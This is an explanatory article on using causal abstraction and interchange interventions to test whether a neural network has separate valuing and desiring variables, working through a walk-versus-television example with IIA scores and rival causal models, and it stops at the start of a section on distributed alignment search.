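# Testing whether a neural network implements separate valuing and desiring systems: causal abstraction and interchange interventions

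## Valuing, desiring and what it means for a network to implement a model

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a complicated system is true. Researchers use it to test claims about what happens inside neural networks. They write down a small model of the computation they suspect the network performs, change part of the network's internal state, and check whether the output changes as the small model predicts.

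People sometimes judge one option best and choose another. In moral psychology, some philosophers explain this by holding that valuing (rating something as good) and desiring (feeling drawn to it) belong to separate systems. A language model could show the same mismatch by naming one option as best in response to one prompt and picking a different one in response to the next. Whether two systems cause the mismatch is a question about the model's internals, and stating it properly takes both philosophy and engineering.

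### Two systems, or desires about desires

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson gave the distinction between valuing and desiring its best-known modern form. An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields judgments about what to do all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that move the agent to act. In Watson's example of a conflict between the two, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, presumably, people value both options, but the strength of their desires doesn't match how much they value each one. For example, someone might think a walk would be better than another hour of television but stay on the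 sofa.

A value differs from a mere desire in where the want comes from. A person may want to eat because they are hungry, because food is nourishing, or because eating is pleasant, and what they want is the same each time. Watson expected the valuing and desiring systems to overlap a great deal, because to value something is also to want it. He thought that an alleged value that never inclined its owner to act would not be a value, and conceded that these points make the distinction hard to draw in terms of behaviour.

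Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) had already described inner conflict without a second source of motivation. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. This second want is a second-order volition, meaning a want about which desire should move one to act. Frankfurt meant this as an account of free will. Some philosophers have extended the idea to valuing, though Sayre-McCord and Smith note in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (2014) that Frankfurt himself rejects the extension.

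Watson objected that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them special standing. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by a decisive commitment, but Watson found this arbitrary. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper raises a similar objection to Watson's view. If a self has two independent sources of motivation, she argues, it remains open which of them is authoritative for that self.

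David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, identified valuing something with a higher-order desire, the desire to desire it. In a summary attached to the 1999 reprint, Lewis describes the theory as internalist, meaning that it ties value conceptually to motivation. Michael Smith observes that valuing then has two strengths, that of the higher-order desire and that of the desire it aims at. The first might represent how certain a person is that something is good, and the second how much it matters. A causal model that represents "how good" with a single number conflates the two.

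These philosophers' accounts imply different causal diagrams, though none of them drew one. Let the variable V represent how good an option is by the agent's own standards, and D how strongly the agent is moved towards it. The agent's verdict is the option it names as best, and its choice is the option it picks. On Watson's account, facts about an option affect V and D by separate routes. The verdict depends on V and the choice on D, but V also affects D because valuing something brings some desire for it. Raising D directly would change the choice but not the verdict, except when a strong desire temporarily influences the agent's judgment, a case Watson discusses.

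Frankfurt's second-order volitions take first-order desires as input and affect which of them prevails, so they come after the desires and before the choice. Without the addict's craving, the volition against it would have no object. Watson thought this reversed the usual order, since people mostly begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing and only later, if ever, ask which of their desires should prevail.

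Lewis's causal structure is closer to Watson's. A person can want to want exercise without yet having any wish to exercise, so valuing doesn't require an existing desire and can act on D from upstream, as V does for Watson. The two accounts differ in the mechanism behind valuing and desiring. If valuing is a desire about a desire, then on the natural reading one mechanism produces both, and weakening it should weaken valuing and desiring together. Watson gives them independent sources, so appetite can fade while judgment stays the same. Separate V and D variables would fit either account, so finding them would not be enough for an experimenter to distinguish the two.

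Watson also supplies the simplest alternative to both. God, as traditionally conceived, acts from judgment alone, while animals are normally thought to act from appetite and passion alone. In the one-system model of such agents, a single variable replaces V and D. A test for two systems has to be able to distinguish a network that implements this model from one with Watson's division.

### Inside a transformer

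Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network updates the list by adding to its values. Components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small sub-network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a prediction of what comes next. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare each list to an addressable memory that successive components read from and write to. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer.

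Networks usually spread a concept over many of the numbers in a hidden state and use the same numbers for many concepts. They can even represent more features than they have numbers, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers therefore look for directions that correspond to concepts. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the state, and the weighted sum of those numbers is the state's position along the direction. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the position is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding the direction to the state gives (3.6, 1.8) and moves the position to 3.6. The position along the direction at right angles, (−0.8, 0.6), is −1.8 both before and after. So if V lay along one direction and D along another at right angles to it, a researcher could change either without changing the other.

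### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated rule, that tells us what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give an example with two light bulbs in a room that has a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on, and L whether there is light in the room:

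B₁ = E₁, B₂ = E₂, L = B₁ or B₂ or E₃

The E terms stand for outside influences such as daylight, and each is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Without intervention, the room is lit seven times in eight.

Unscrewing the first bulb is an intervention that replaces the rule B₁ = E₁ in the model with B₁ = 0 and leaves every other rule in place, so the chance of light drops to three in four. Setting a variable is different from observing it. If we observe that the room is dark, we can infer that the first bulb is off. But if we set L to 0 in the model, B₁ is still 1 half the time, because no rule computes B₁ from L.

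A neural network is already a causal model with many variables. Every number in its hidden states follows from earlier numbers by an exact rule, and a researcher can overwrite any of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that unobserved variables, the usual difficulty in causal inference, are not a problem in a system this closed and controllable.

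In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces a component's state with one from a real run on a different input. This avoids using an arbitrary value, which may put the network into a state that no input would produce. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" (the source) and stores its internal states, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" (the base) with one component's state replaced by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component held information the model uses to produce its answer.

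### Why decoding and behaviour leave the question open

An easier method is to train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some property from the network's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

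Geiger and colleagues measured this gap in BERT, an early transformer that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They looked for an inner variable representing the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes detected this relation at nearly every location tested, even after a correction for what a probe can learn by itself. Interchange interventions found only a few locations where the information affected the answer in the right way.

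The same thing could easily happen with values. Given a prompt about a healthy salad and a tempting cake, any competent language model will probably encode both descriptions in its hidden states. A probe for "which option is healthier" could therefore succeed even if the model's verdicts and choices never depend on health.

Behaviour has the opposite weakness, since it shows what a network outputs but not how the network computes it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits for a matching task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The first circuit works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The second computes the answer from all four items in one step. It also has a variable for whether the first pair matches, but its output does not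 depend on that variable. The circuits give the same answer on every input, and a probe would find the first-pair variable in both. Overwriting that variable with its opposite flips the first circuit's answer but leaves the second's unchanged.

As with these circuits, several mechanisms could explain why a language model names the salad as best but picks the cake. The model could have separate V and D variables, a single variable that it converts into words differently for the two forms of question, or a learned tendency to write like people who give in to temptation. More transcripts of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities. Millière and Buckner draw a similar lesson from tests of whether models can attribute false beliefs to others. One researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on the standard stories. Another then found that performance got significantly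 worse after small changes to the stories that left the required inference the same.

### Matching interventions, matching effects

Causal abstraction puts a stricter demand on the inner structure. A researcher specifies a high-level model, the small causal model that the network might implement, and pairs each of its variables with some part of the network's internal state. On this view, the network implements the high-level model if matching interventions have matching effects, so that setting a variable in the model has the same effect on the model's output as setting the paired state has on the network's output.

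The idea predates its use on neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues asked when a detailed and a coarse model of the same system are consistent, and proposed that the two must agree about the effects of interventions. Their example is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results because the total combines LDL, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so no consistent causal model can use the total as its variable. "How much the agent favours an option" may be a similar variable. If raising V and raising D have different effects on what an agent says and does, a model that adds them together will fail in the same way.

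Beckers and Halpern begin *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) by asking when a model in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model in terms of neurons, which is close to the question here. They found the 2017 definition too permissive because it let a well-chosen probability distribution hide real differences between models and allowed a free choice of which low-level intervention corresponds to which high-level one. They proposed a series of stricter definitions, the last of which, constructive abstraction, sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and maps each group to one high-level variable.

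One of their examples shows that whether a simpler model matches a detailed one depends on which interventions are allowed. Ninety-nine voters fall into three blocs, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. A model with one vote total per bloc predicts the effects of the advertisements. But if an intervention changes only voter 3's vote, it is unclear what the matching change to the bloc model would be.

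Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to trained networks, using interchange interventions as the test. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is a small model that first computes x + y and then adds z. If the model runs on (1, 2, 3) but its intermediate sum is set to the value it has on (4, 5, 6), the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network holds x + y at some location, copying that location's state from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) should also give 12. The hypothesis stands if the model and the network agree in this way for every pair of inputs, and if the same holds for the location paired with z.

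Real networks match a high-level model less neatly. On the sentence task, BERT reached 88% accuracy and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%. The researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs, made every possible swap among them, and looked for the largest subset within which all the swaps came out as the high-level model predicted. For almost every variable they tested, that subset was a substantial share of the examples in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. For the relation between the objects, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective describing the first sentence's object. BERT therefore implements the high-level model only partially, since the match is established for some inputs and not for the rest. Anyone looking for V and D in a language model should expect a similar result at best.

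*Causal Abstraction* (2023) later extended the theory to other ways of intervening on networks, including steering, in which researchers push hidden states in a chosen direction. In the philosophy of computation, Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after the system's variables are re-described. They claim only that this condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Their matching circuits show why. In the second circuit, comparing the idle variable with the final answer recovers whether the second pair match. If we re-describe the circuit's variables using this comparison, and allow the more elaborate interventions that go with the new description, the second circuit becomes the first.

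## Writing the two-system hypothesis and testing it by swapping internal states

A researcher looking for Watson's division inside a network must first write it as a causal model with a definite rule for every variable. A very small model is enough to show how the test works and where it can mislead.

Take an agent deciding between a walk and another hour of television. Each prompt contains three cues, and each cue is either 1 or 0:

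- w is 1 if the walk meets the agent's standards (it is trying to get fitter) and 0 if it doesn't (it has a sprained ankle and thinks it should rest).
- l is 1 if something about the walk attracts the agent, such as friends waiting at the far end, and 0 if nothing does.
- k is 1 if the prompt tells the agent to act on its judgment, and 0 if the prompt leaves that instruction out.

The network answers two questions about each prompt. Its verdict is the option it names as best, and its choice is the option it picks. In both cases 1 stands for the walk and 0 for television. The two-system model has four rules:

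V = w
D = l
verdict = V
choice = V if k = 1, otherwise D

| w | l | k | V | D | Verdict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

V and D differ on four of the eight prompts, which are called conflict prompts. On two of those, the agent names one option as best and picks the other. With w = 1, l = 0 and k = 0, it thinks the walk would be better but stays on the sofa. With w = 0, l = 1 and k = 0, it thinks staying on the sofa would be better but goes for the walk on a bad ankle. On the other two conflict prompts, the instruction makes the agent pick the option it names as best.

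The model is cruder than Watson's account. Its variables have no degrees of strength, and V has no influence on D.

### Rivals that give the same answers

Other causal models give some or all of the answers in the table. The simplest is a one-system model in which a single binary variable, an overall score for the walk, drives both outputs. Behaviour alone rules this model out, because when k = 0 the four combinations of w and l require four different pairs of answers. A variable with two values can produce only two pairs, however the network turns the score into words. This argument assumes that w and l affect the outputs only through the score. If the choice also depended directly on l, the network would have a second route to action, and the score alone would not determine the choice.

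Suppose instead that V drives the verdict and never the choice. In the plainest version the choice always equals D, which the two conflict prompts with k = 1 exclude, because there the choice has to follow w. But a network could get those prompts right by carrying w to the choice along a separate route that bypasses V:

choice = w if k = 1, otherwise D

This verdict-only model gives the same answers as the two-system model on all eight prompts, but its V affects only what the agent says. V never inclines the agent to act, so it does not represent valuing by Watson's standard.

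In the chain model, V does affect the choice, but only by changing D:

V = w
D = V if k = 1, otherwise l
verdict = V
choice = D

This fits the view that judgment moves people only by producing a desire. Again the eight answers are the same.

The merged model is a one-system model whose single variable, M, has four values, one for each combination of w and l. The verdict depends on M, and the choice depends on M and k. Four values are enough for four pairs of answers, so the argument against the binary score does not apply. The merged model is also harder to refute than the others, because it is true of any network that implements the two-system model. *Causal Abstraction* lists merging variables among the basic operations that turn a detailed model into a coarser one, and M is V and D merged. At most, a test can show that M's two parts can change separately, which the merged model leaves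 out. That result would not settle whether the two parts amount to two systems.

A network could also store the same information in a different code, for example as w together with whether w and l agree. The main dispute about the method is how much recoding to allow.

So behaviour rules out the binary score and the model in which choice always follows D. No amount of prompting with these cues can rule out the verdict-only, chain or merged models, and only a test on the network's internals can provide evidence against them.

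### A swap worked by hand

In an interchange intervention on the causal model, the researcher runs the model on the base input but fixes one variable at the value it takes on the source input. The model then computes everything downstream of that variable as usual. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* also covers swapping several variables at once, each possibly from a different source.

Let the base be w = 1, l = 0, k = 0. The walk would do the agent good, but nothing about it appeals to them. Let the source be w = 0, l = 1, k = 0, where the agent has a bad ankle and friends are waiting. On the source, V = 0 and D = 1. The cue k is never swapped, so it keeps its base value.

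| Swapped from the source | V | D | Verdict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V and D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent initially approves of the walk but stays in. Swapping only V makes it disapprove of the walk, and it still stays in. Swapping only D makes it go for the walk without changing its opinion. If both are swapped, the agent disapproves of the walk and goes.

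The researcher then does the same to the network, swapping the part of the hidden state that they have paired with V. If the network now names television as best and still picks television, its output matches that of the two-system model. The test assumes that the researcher knows which part of the state to swap, and finding that part is a separate problem.

Agreement on this pair of prompts would be weak evidence for the two-system model, because the verdict-only and chain models make the same predictions. With k = 0 in both prompts, the choice follows D, and D equals l in all three models. Changing k to 1 in both the base and the source makes their predictions differ. Each cell below gives the verdict and then the choice after the swap. Before any swap, both are 1.

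| Model | V swapped | D swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-system | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Verdict-only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Chain | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Merged, with inseparable parts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row describes a network in which V and D cannot change separately, so any attempt to swap one replaces both. Each row has a different combination of entries in the first two columns, so if a network followed one of these models exactly, swapping V alone and then D alone on this one pair would show which model it followed.

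Swapping both variables adds nothing here, since each model gives the same answers as when only V is swapped. On other pairs, it is a useful check that the two parts together carry all the information that affects the output.

The chain model's result depends on where the researcher makes the swap. A network that implements the chain model must hold l somewhere before it computes D, and swapping that earlier state gives the same results as the two-system model. The models then differ only in whether another variable comes between V and the choice, so the researcher has to look for that variable among the states closest to the choice.

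### Counting how often the predictions come true

Real networks make mistakes, and each prompt type has many possible wordings, so researchers summarise a large number of swaps in one figure. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compute it over every combination of base and source. With eight prompts that makes 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, so for a variable X:

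IIA(X) = (number of pairs on which the network's verdict and choice both match the prediction after swapping X) / 64

In eight of these pairs, the base and the source are the same prompt, so the swap changes nothing and the pair tests only whether the network answers that prompt correctly.

The result of a swap can depend on which input is the source and which is the base, so testing only one direction can be misleading. In an experiment from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a language model answered multiple-choice questions, some with their usual answer labels and some with digits instead. The swap moved the model's answer to the source's position on 92–96% of pairs when the source had digit labels, but on only 45–49% when the base had them, even though the model answered 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly without a swap.

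For many of the 64 pairs, the two-system model predicts that the output will stay as it was. A swap with no effect on the network gets all of those right, so its score is the baseline for judging any other. It is easy to count:

- Swapping V changes the prediction whenever the base and source differ in w, which happens in half the pairs. Doing nothing is right on the other 32 of 64.
- Swapping D changes the prediction only if the base has k = 0 and the source has a different l. Four bases and four sources for each make 16 such pairs, so doing nothing is right on 48 of 64.
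- Swapping both leaves the prediction unchanged in two cases. If the base has k = 1, the source must have the same w, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. If the base has k = 0, the source must share both w and l, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. Doing nothing is right on 24 of 64.

Swapping a part of the network that has no bearing on the answers would also give an IIA of 75% for D, so that score is not evidence of partial success. The baseline for both variables stays at three-eighths (192 of 512 cases) if V and D come from separate sources.

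A score computed only on the pairs where the prediction changes doesn't have this problem, because a swap that has no effect scores zero on them. The next table gives the score over all 64 pairs for networks that follow each model exactly, with the score on the changed pairs in brackets.

| Network | V swapped | D swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-system | 64 (32 of 32) | 64 (16 of 16) | 64 (40 of 40) |
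| Verdict-only | 48 (16 of 32) | 64 (16 of 16) | 48 (24 of 40) |
| Chain | 64 (32 of 32) | 40 (12 of 16) | 48 (30 of 40) |
| Merged, with inseparable parts | 48 (24 of 32) | 32 (8 of 16) | 64 (40 of 40) |
| The swap has no effect | 32 (0 of 32) | 48 (0 of 16) | 24 (0 of 40) |

If a researcher pooled all three kinds of swap, the verdict-only network would score a respectable 160 out of 192, or 83%, even though the supposed valuing variable never influences its choices.

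Testing only the changed pairs is not enough either. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) describes experiments that used only pairs on which the predicted output differed from the original one, so that any effect would be visible. Here, that restriction would hide 20 of the 24 errors the chain network makes when D is swapped, because the two-system model predicts no change on those 20 pairs. The network's overall score of 40 is lower than the score for making no swap. Most of the errors come from bases with k = 1, where D should not affect the output but does in this network. A report should therefore give separate scores for pairs where the output should change and pairs where it should stay the same.

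Averages can also hide where a hypothesis fails. The verdict-only network scored 48 out of 64 for V, with 32 out of 32 when the base had k = 0 but only 16 out of 32 when it had k = 1. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of breakdown into a method. They trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, to judge whether statements of the form "(A and B) or C" were true, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then deliberately tested a hypothesis that was too coarse, with one variable for the final answer and no intermediate variables. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78 at one location in the network.

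Li and colleagues grouped the inputs by which ones could replace each other in swaps. In the group where the hypothesis held, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was effectively C, and a state that tracked only C could be mistaken for one that tracked the whole answer. In the other group, "A and B" was nearly always true. From this difference, they identified the missing variable, and by repeating the procedure they recovered the full structure of the task. For V and D, the obvious first step is to separate the prompts by k, since k determines which of the two the choice should follow.

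The score also depends on how researchers sample the swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a procedure in which a random mask determines which high-level variables to swap each time. With two variables there are four possible masks, one of which swaps neither. If all four were equally likely, doing nothing would score 66% in the example here. Li and colleagues count a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the high-level model. Under this stricter count, doing nothing scores 24 out of 64. None of these conventions is wrong, but an IIA figure means little unless the reader knows which one produced it and what the baseline was.

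It helps to compare rival high-level models on the same network. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the matching task that the two circuits described earlier perform. They tested three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The model with a variable for whether the items in each pair match reached an IIA of 1.00 in the best setting. A model whose only variable was the identity of the first item never exceeded 0.55, when guessing would give about 0.5.

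Geiger and colleagues suggest using such rankings to tell which model is the better approximation when none is perfect. But the remaining model, which had a variable for whether the first pair matched and none for the second, scored 0.99. It is a less detailed version of the top-scoring model, so it must be true if that model is. The merged model is likewise a less detailed version of the two-system model, so a high score for M should not count against separate variables.

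### Why the prompts have to contain conflicts

In a simple example, a system has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which happen to be equal in every case anyone tries. The output copies X₁ through an intermediate step, and X₂ has no effect on it.

A high-level model can pass the test even if its input is paired with the wrong variable. Suppose the model's input determines a middle variable, which determines the output. We pair the input with X₂, which has no effect, and the middle variable with the system's intermediate step. The model predicts the right output on every input tried, even when someone sets the middle variable by hand. The error appears only on an input such as X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, where the model predicts 0 and the system produces 1.

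The model predicts perfectly on inputs where X₁ and X₂ agree, so one could defend it by limiting it to those inputs. But people study mechanisms partly to learn what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, and this model would mislead them when X₁ and X₂ disagree.

The same thing can happen with valuing and desiring. A reversed network could have verdicts that follow what attracts the agent and choices that follow the agent's standards, unless k = 1, when the choices follow attraction. If the researcher uses only the four prompts on which w and l agree, and pairs V with the state that drives the verdicts, this network passes every test, with 16 out of 16 pairs for V, for D and for both together.

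Swaps between these prompts can create a conflict inside the network, because V can come from one prompt and D from another. The swaps therefore test how each state affects the outputs, but not what each state depends on. The researcher would wrongly conclude that V tracks the agent's standards, when it tracks attraction. A single conflict prompt (w = 1, l = 0) exposes this error without any swapping, because the reversed network names television as best.

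Real networks make similar substitutions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two is relevant, and the network has to output whether that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits were colored close to red and low ones close to green.

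Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit so that shape and colour could disagree, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answers 26% of the time, because they had learned to go by colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, this rate fell to 3%.

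Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that if two candidate models differ only in situations that never occur in the data, no method that relies on the data alone can determine which is right, even with more data of the same kind.

A language model's training text may contain the same correlation, if people mostly want what they think is good. Some networks might therefore have a single variable where the researcher is looking for two. The correlation is also a reason to set w and l independently in the test, with conflicts on half of the prompts, as in the table of eight.

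In the same study, Khanzadeh and colleagues warn against being too selective in choosing swaps. They designed a procedure that saves effort by trying only interventions on which the remaining candidate models disagree. It discards the candidates that fail and stops when the rest agree with one another. If the true model is among the candidates, the survivors are guaranteed to be right about every intervention in the chosen range.

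But three of the networks had an internal unit much like V in the verdict-only model. The unit held the right information about the first digit, but the network decided where to look by a separate route, so setting the unit by hand changed nothing. The unit had an effect in every candidate model, so the procedure did not test whether it had one in the network. In one setting, 97% of the procedure's runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

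A researcher who compares only the two-system, chain and merged models could make the same mistake, because in all three, V influences the choice when k = 1. Eight prompts give only 64 pairs, so the researcher can avoid the problem by running all of them for each swap.

### Writing the prompts

In the two-system model V is just a copy of w, so a swap test for V can be too easy to pass. Suppose the researcher swaps the network's states at the words that express w before the network has processed them. This has the same effect as giving the network a different prompt from the table. Any network that answers the eight prompts correctly, including a verdict-only network, will therefore score 64 out of 64 on V.

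To avoid this, w should be something the network has to work out. One sentence of the prompt could say whether the agent is trying to get fitter or to rest an injury, and another whether the walk is steep or gentle. The walk meets the agent's standards if it is steep and the agent is trying to get fitter, or if it is gentle and the agent is trying to rest. The network therefore needs both sentences to work out w. The researcher can do the same for l, with one sentence about the agent's tastes and another about the route.

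This also allows a stricter check. The base is a steep walk for an agent who wants to get fitter, and the source is a gentle walk for an agent who wants to rest. Both have w = 1, so swapping V should change nothing. If the swapped state held the agent's goal instead, the swap would produce an agent who wants to rest but faces a steep walk, and the verdict would flip.

Geiger and colleagues found this problem in a version of BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. A part of the hidden state that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", turned out to split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. In their network for comparing pairs, the representation of whether two items matched did not split into representations of the items themselves.

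*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) reports an experiment on a different subject with nearly the same design as the walk example. Minder and colleagues gave language models a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital of France, and told them either to go by the statement or to ignore it. The instruction determines which of two conflicting answers the model should give, just as k determines whether the choice follows V or D. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions. Otherwise, a model that always answered "Paris" would be right half the time.

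The walk example needs a similar rule. Before swapping anything, the researcher should keep only the wordings on which the network gives all the answers in the table. Otherwise a failed swap might mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the network processed the prompt incorrectly. Any conclusion then covers only the wordings that remain. If the network always picks the option it has just named as best, there is no mismatch between verdict and choice to explain.

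Minder and colleagues paired prompts that differed in one respect at a time. For example, to find where the model processes the instruction, they used a base and a source with the same statement and question but opposite instructions. Such pairs are good for finding where a network handles a cue, but they cannot show that V and D are separate. If the base and source differ only in w, swapping V and swapping the whole of M have the same predicted result. The evidence for separate variables comes from the 16 of 64 pairs in which the base and source differ in both w and l, because in those pairs a swap of V that also carries D across can produce the wrong choice.

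### Recording both the verdict and the choice

If the researcher recorded only verdicts, the test would reveal little. The two-system model predicts that swapping D never affects the verdict, so a swap with no effect would score 64 out of 64. The verdict-only network would also score 64 out of 64 on every swap, because it differs from the two-system model only in its choices.

Recording only choices would reveal more, since it would detect both the verdict-only and the chain network. But the model would then describe only a switch between two cues. The same structure fits the experiment on the capital of France, where nobody would call either source of information a value. V is a candidate for valuing because it also determines what the agent says is best. A network might use V for its choices but compute its verdicts from w by a separate route. It would score perfectly on choices alone,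 but would get the verdict wrong on 32 of the 64 pairs when V is swapped.

Asking both questions in one conversation would let the network copy its first answer into the second, so it is safer to run each prompt twice, with the same description and instruction but a different question at the end. In most current language models, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden states before the question are identical in the two runs. The researcher can then swap the same state in both.

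If the only states that behave like V come after the question, the case for the two-system model is weaker. The network might have computed one state for the verdict and another for the choice, and a model with a single V would be wrong about both.

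## Finding the valuing and desiring variables inside a network

The swaps in the walk example assumed the researcher knew which parts of the hidden state held V and D. In a real network, the researcher has to find those parts among thousands of numbers at every layer and token. Researchers now usually use an optimiser to search for the coordinates in which the network behaves most like the high-level model. Whether the result is meaningful depends on what counts as a match, so this section starts with the definitions.

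### Three definitions of abstraction

The loosest definition is exact transformation, which *Causal Abstraction* generalises from the 2017 work on consistency between causal models. It needs two translations. The function τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the model. Write L(i) for the state of the network L under an intervention i, and H(j) for the state of the high-level model H under an intervention j. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

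τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and making it in the model. Suppose i overwrites some numbers in the hidden state, and ω maps this to "set V to 0". If we run the altered network and read off V, D, the verdict and the choice, they must match their values in the two-system model with V set to 0. ω can leave out many interventions, since most ways of overwriting a hidden state correspond to nothing in the model.

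This definition lets τ be as tangled as it likes. V could depend on every neuron in the network, and so could D. Constructive abstraction forbids that, because it gives each high-level variable its own separate group of neurons. Neurons that play no part go into a leftover group, and the translation works one group at a time:

τ(h) = (π_V(h_V), π_D(h_D), …)

Here h_V stands for the values of the neurons in V's group, and π_V is the function that computes V from them. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the first equation holds with this τ and the ω that follows from it.

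*Causal Abstraction* constructs π_V from ordinary runs, so nobody has to write it by hand. π_V assigns V = 1 to whatever values V's group has on a prompt with w = 1. If two prompts that differ in V put the group in the same state, no function can read V from that state, and the alignment fails.

The third definition allows a change of coordinates first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call it distributed abstraction. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state h as a new list z of the same length, and the groups now consist of the new coordinates:

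τ(h) = (π_V(z_V), π_D(z_D), …), where z = φ(h)

The high-level model is then a constructive abstraction of the network as described in the new coordinates. Because φ is invertible, it loses no information, and each change to z corresponds to exactly one change to h, which the researcher can make in the real network. Sutter and colleagues give each layer its own map, so φ cannot mix states from different stages of the computation. They put no other limit on φ, and without further limits almost any network fits any model. In practice, most researchers allow only rotations.

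### Why swapping neurons is not enough

A network from Geiger and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

n₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
n₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if n₁ + n₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. The obvious high-level model stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the first variable's base value with its source value makes both variables 1, so the model predicts yes. Doing the same with the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs no.

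The hypothesis is still right, but the network represents the two inputs along axes tilted by 20° from the neuron axes, so each neuron's activation mixes both inputs. If we rotate the pair (n₁, n₂) back by 20°, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate now produces the state for input (1, 1), and the network outputs yes.

A rotation turns the axes but keeps lengths and right angles the same. Networks usually spread a concept over many neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron search could miss V and D in a network that has both.

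### Distributed alignment search, step by step

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the rotation from data. For the walk example, it would work like this.

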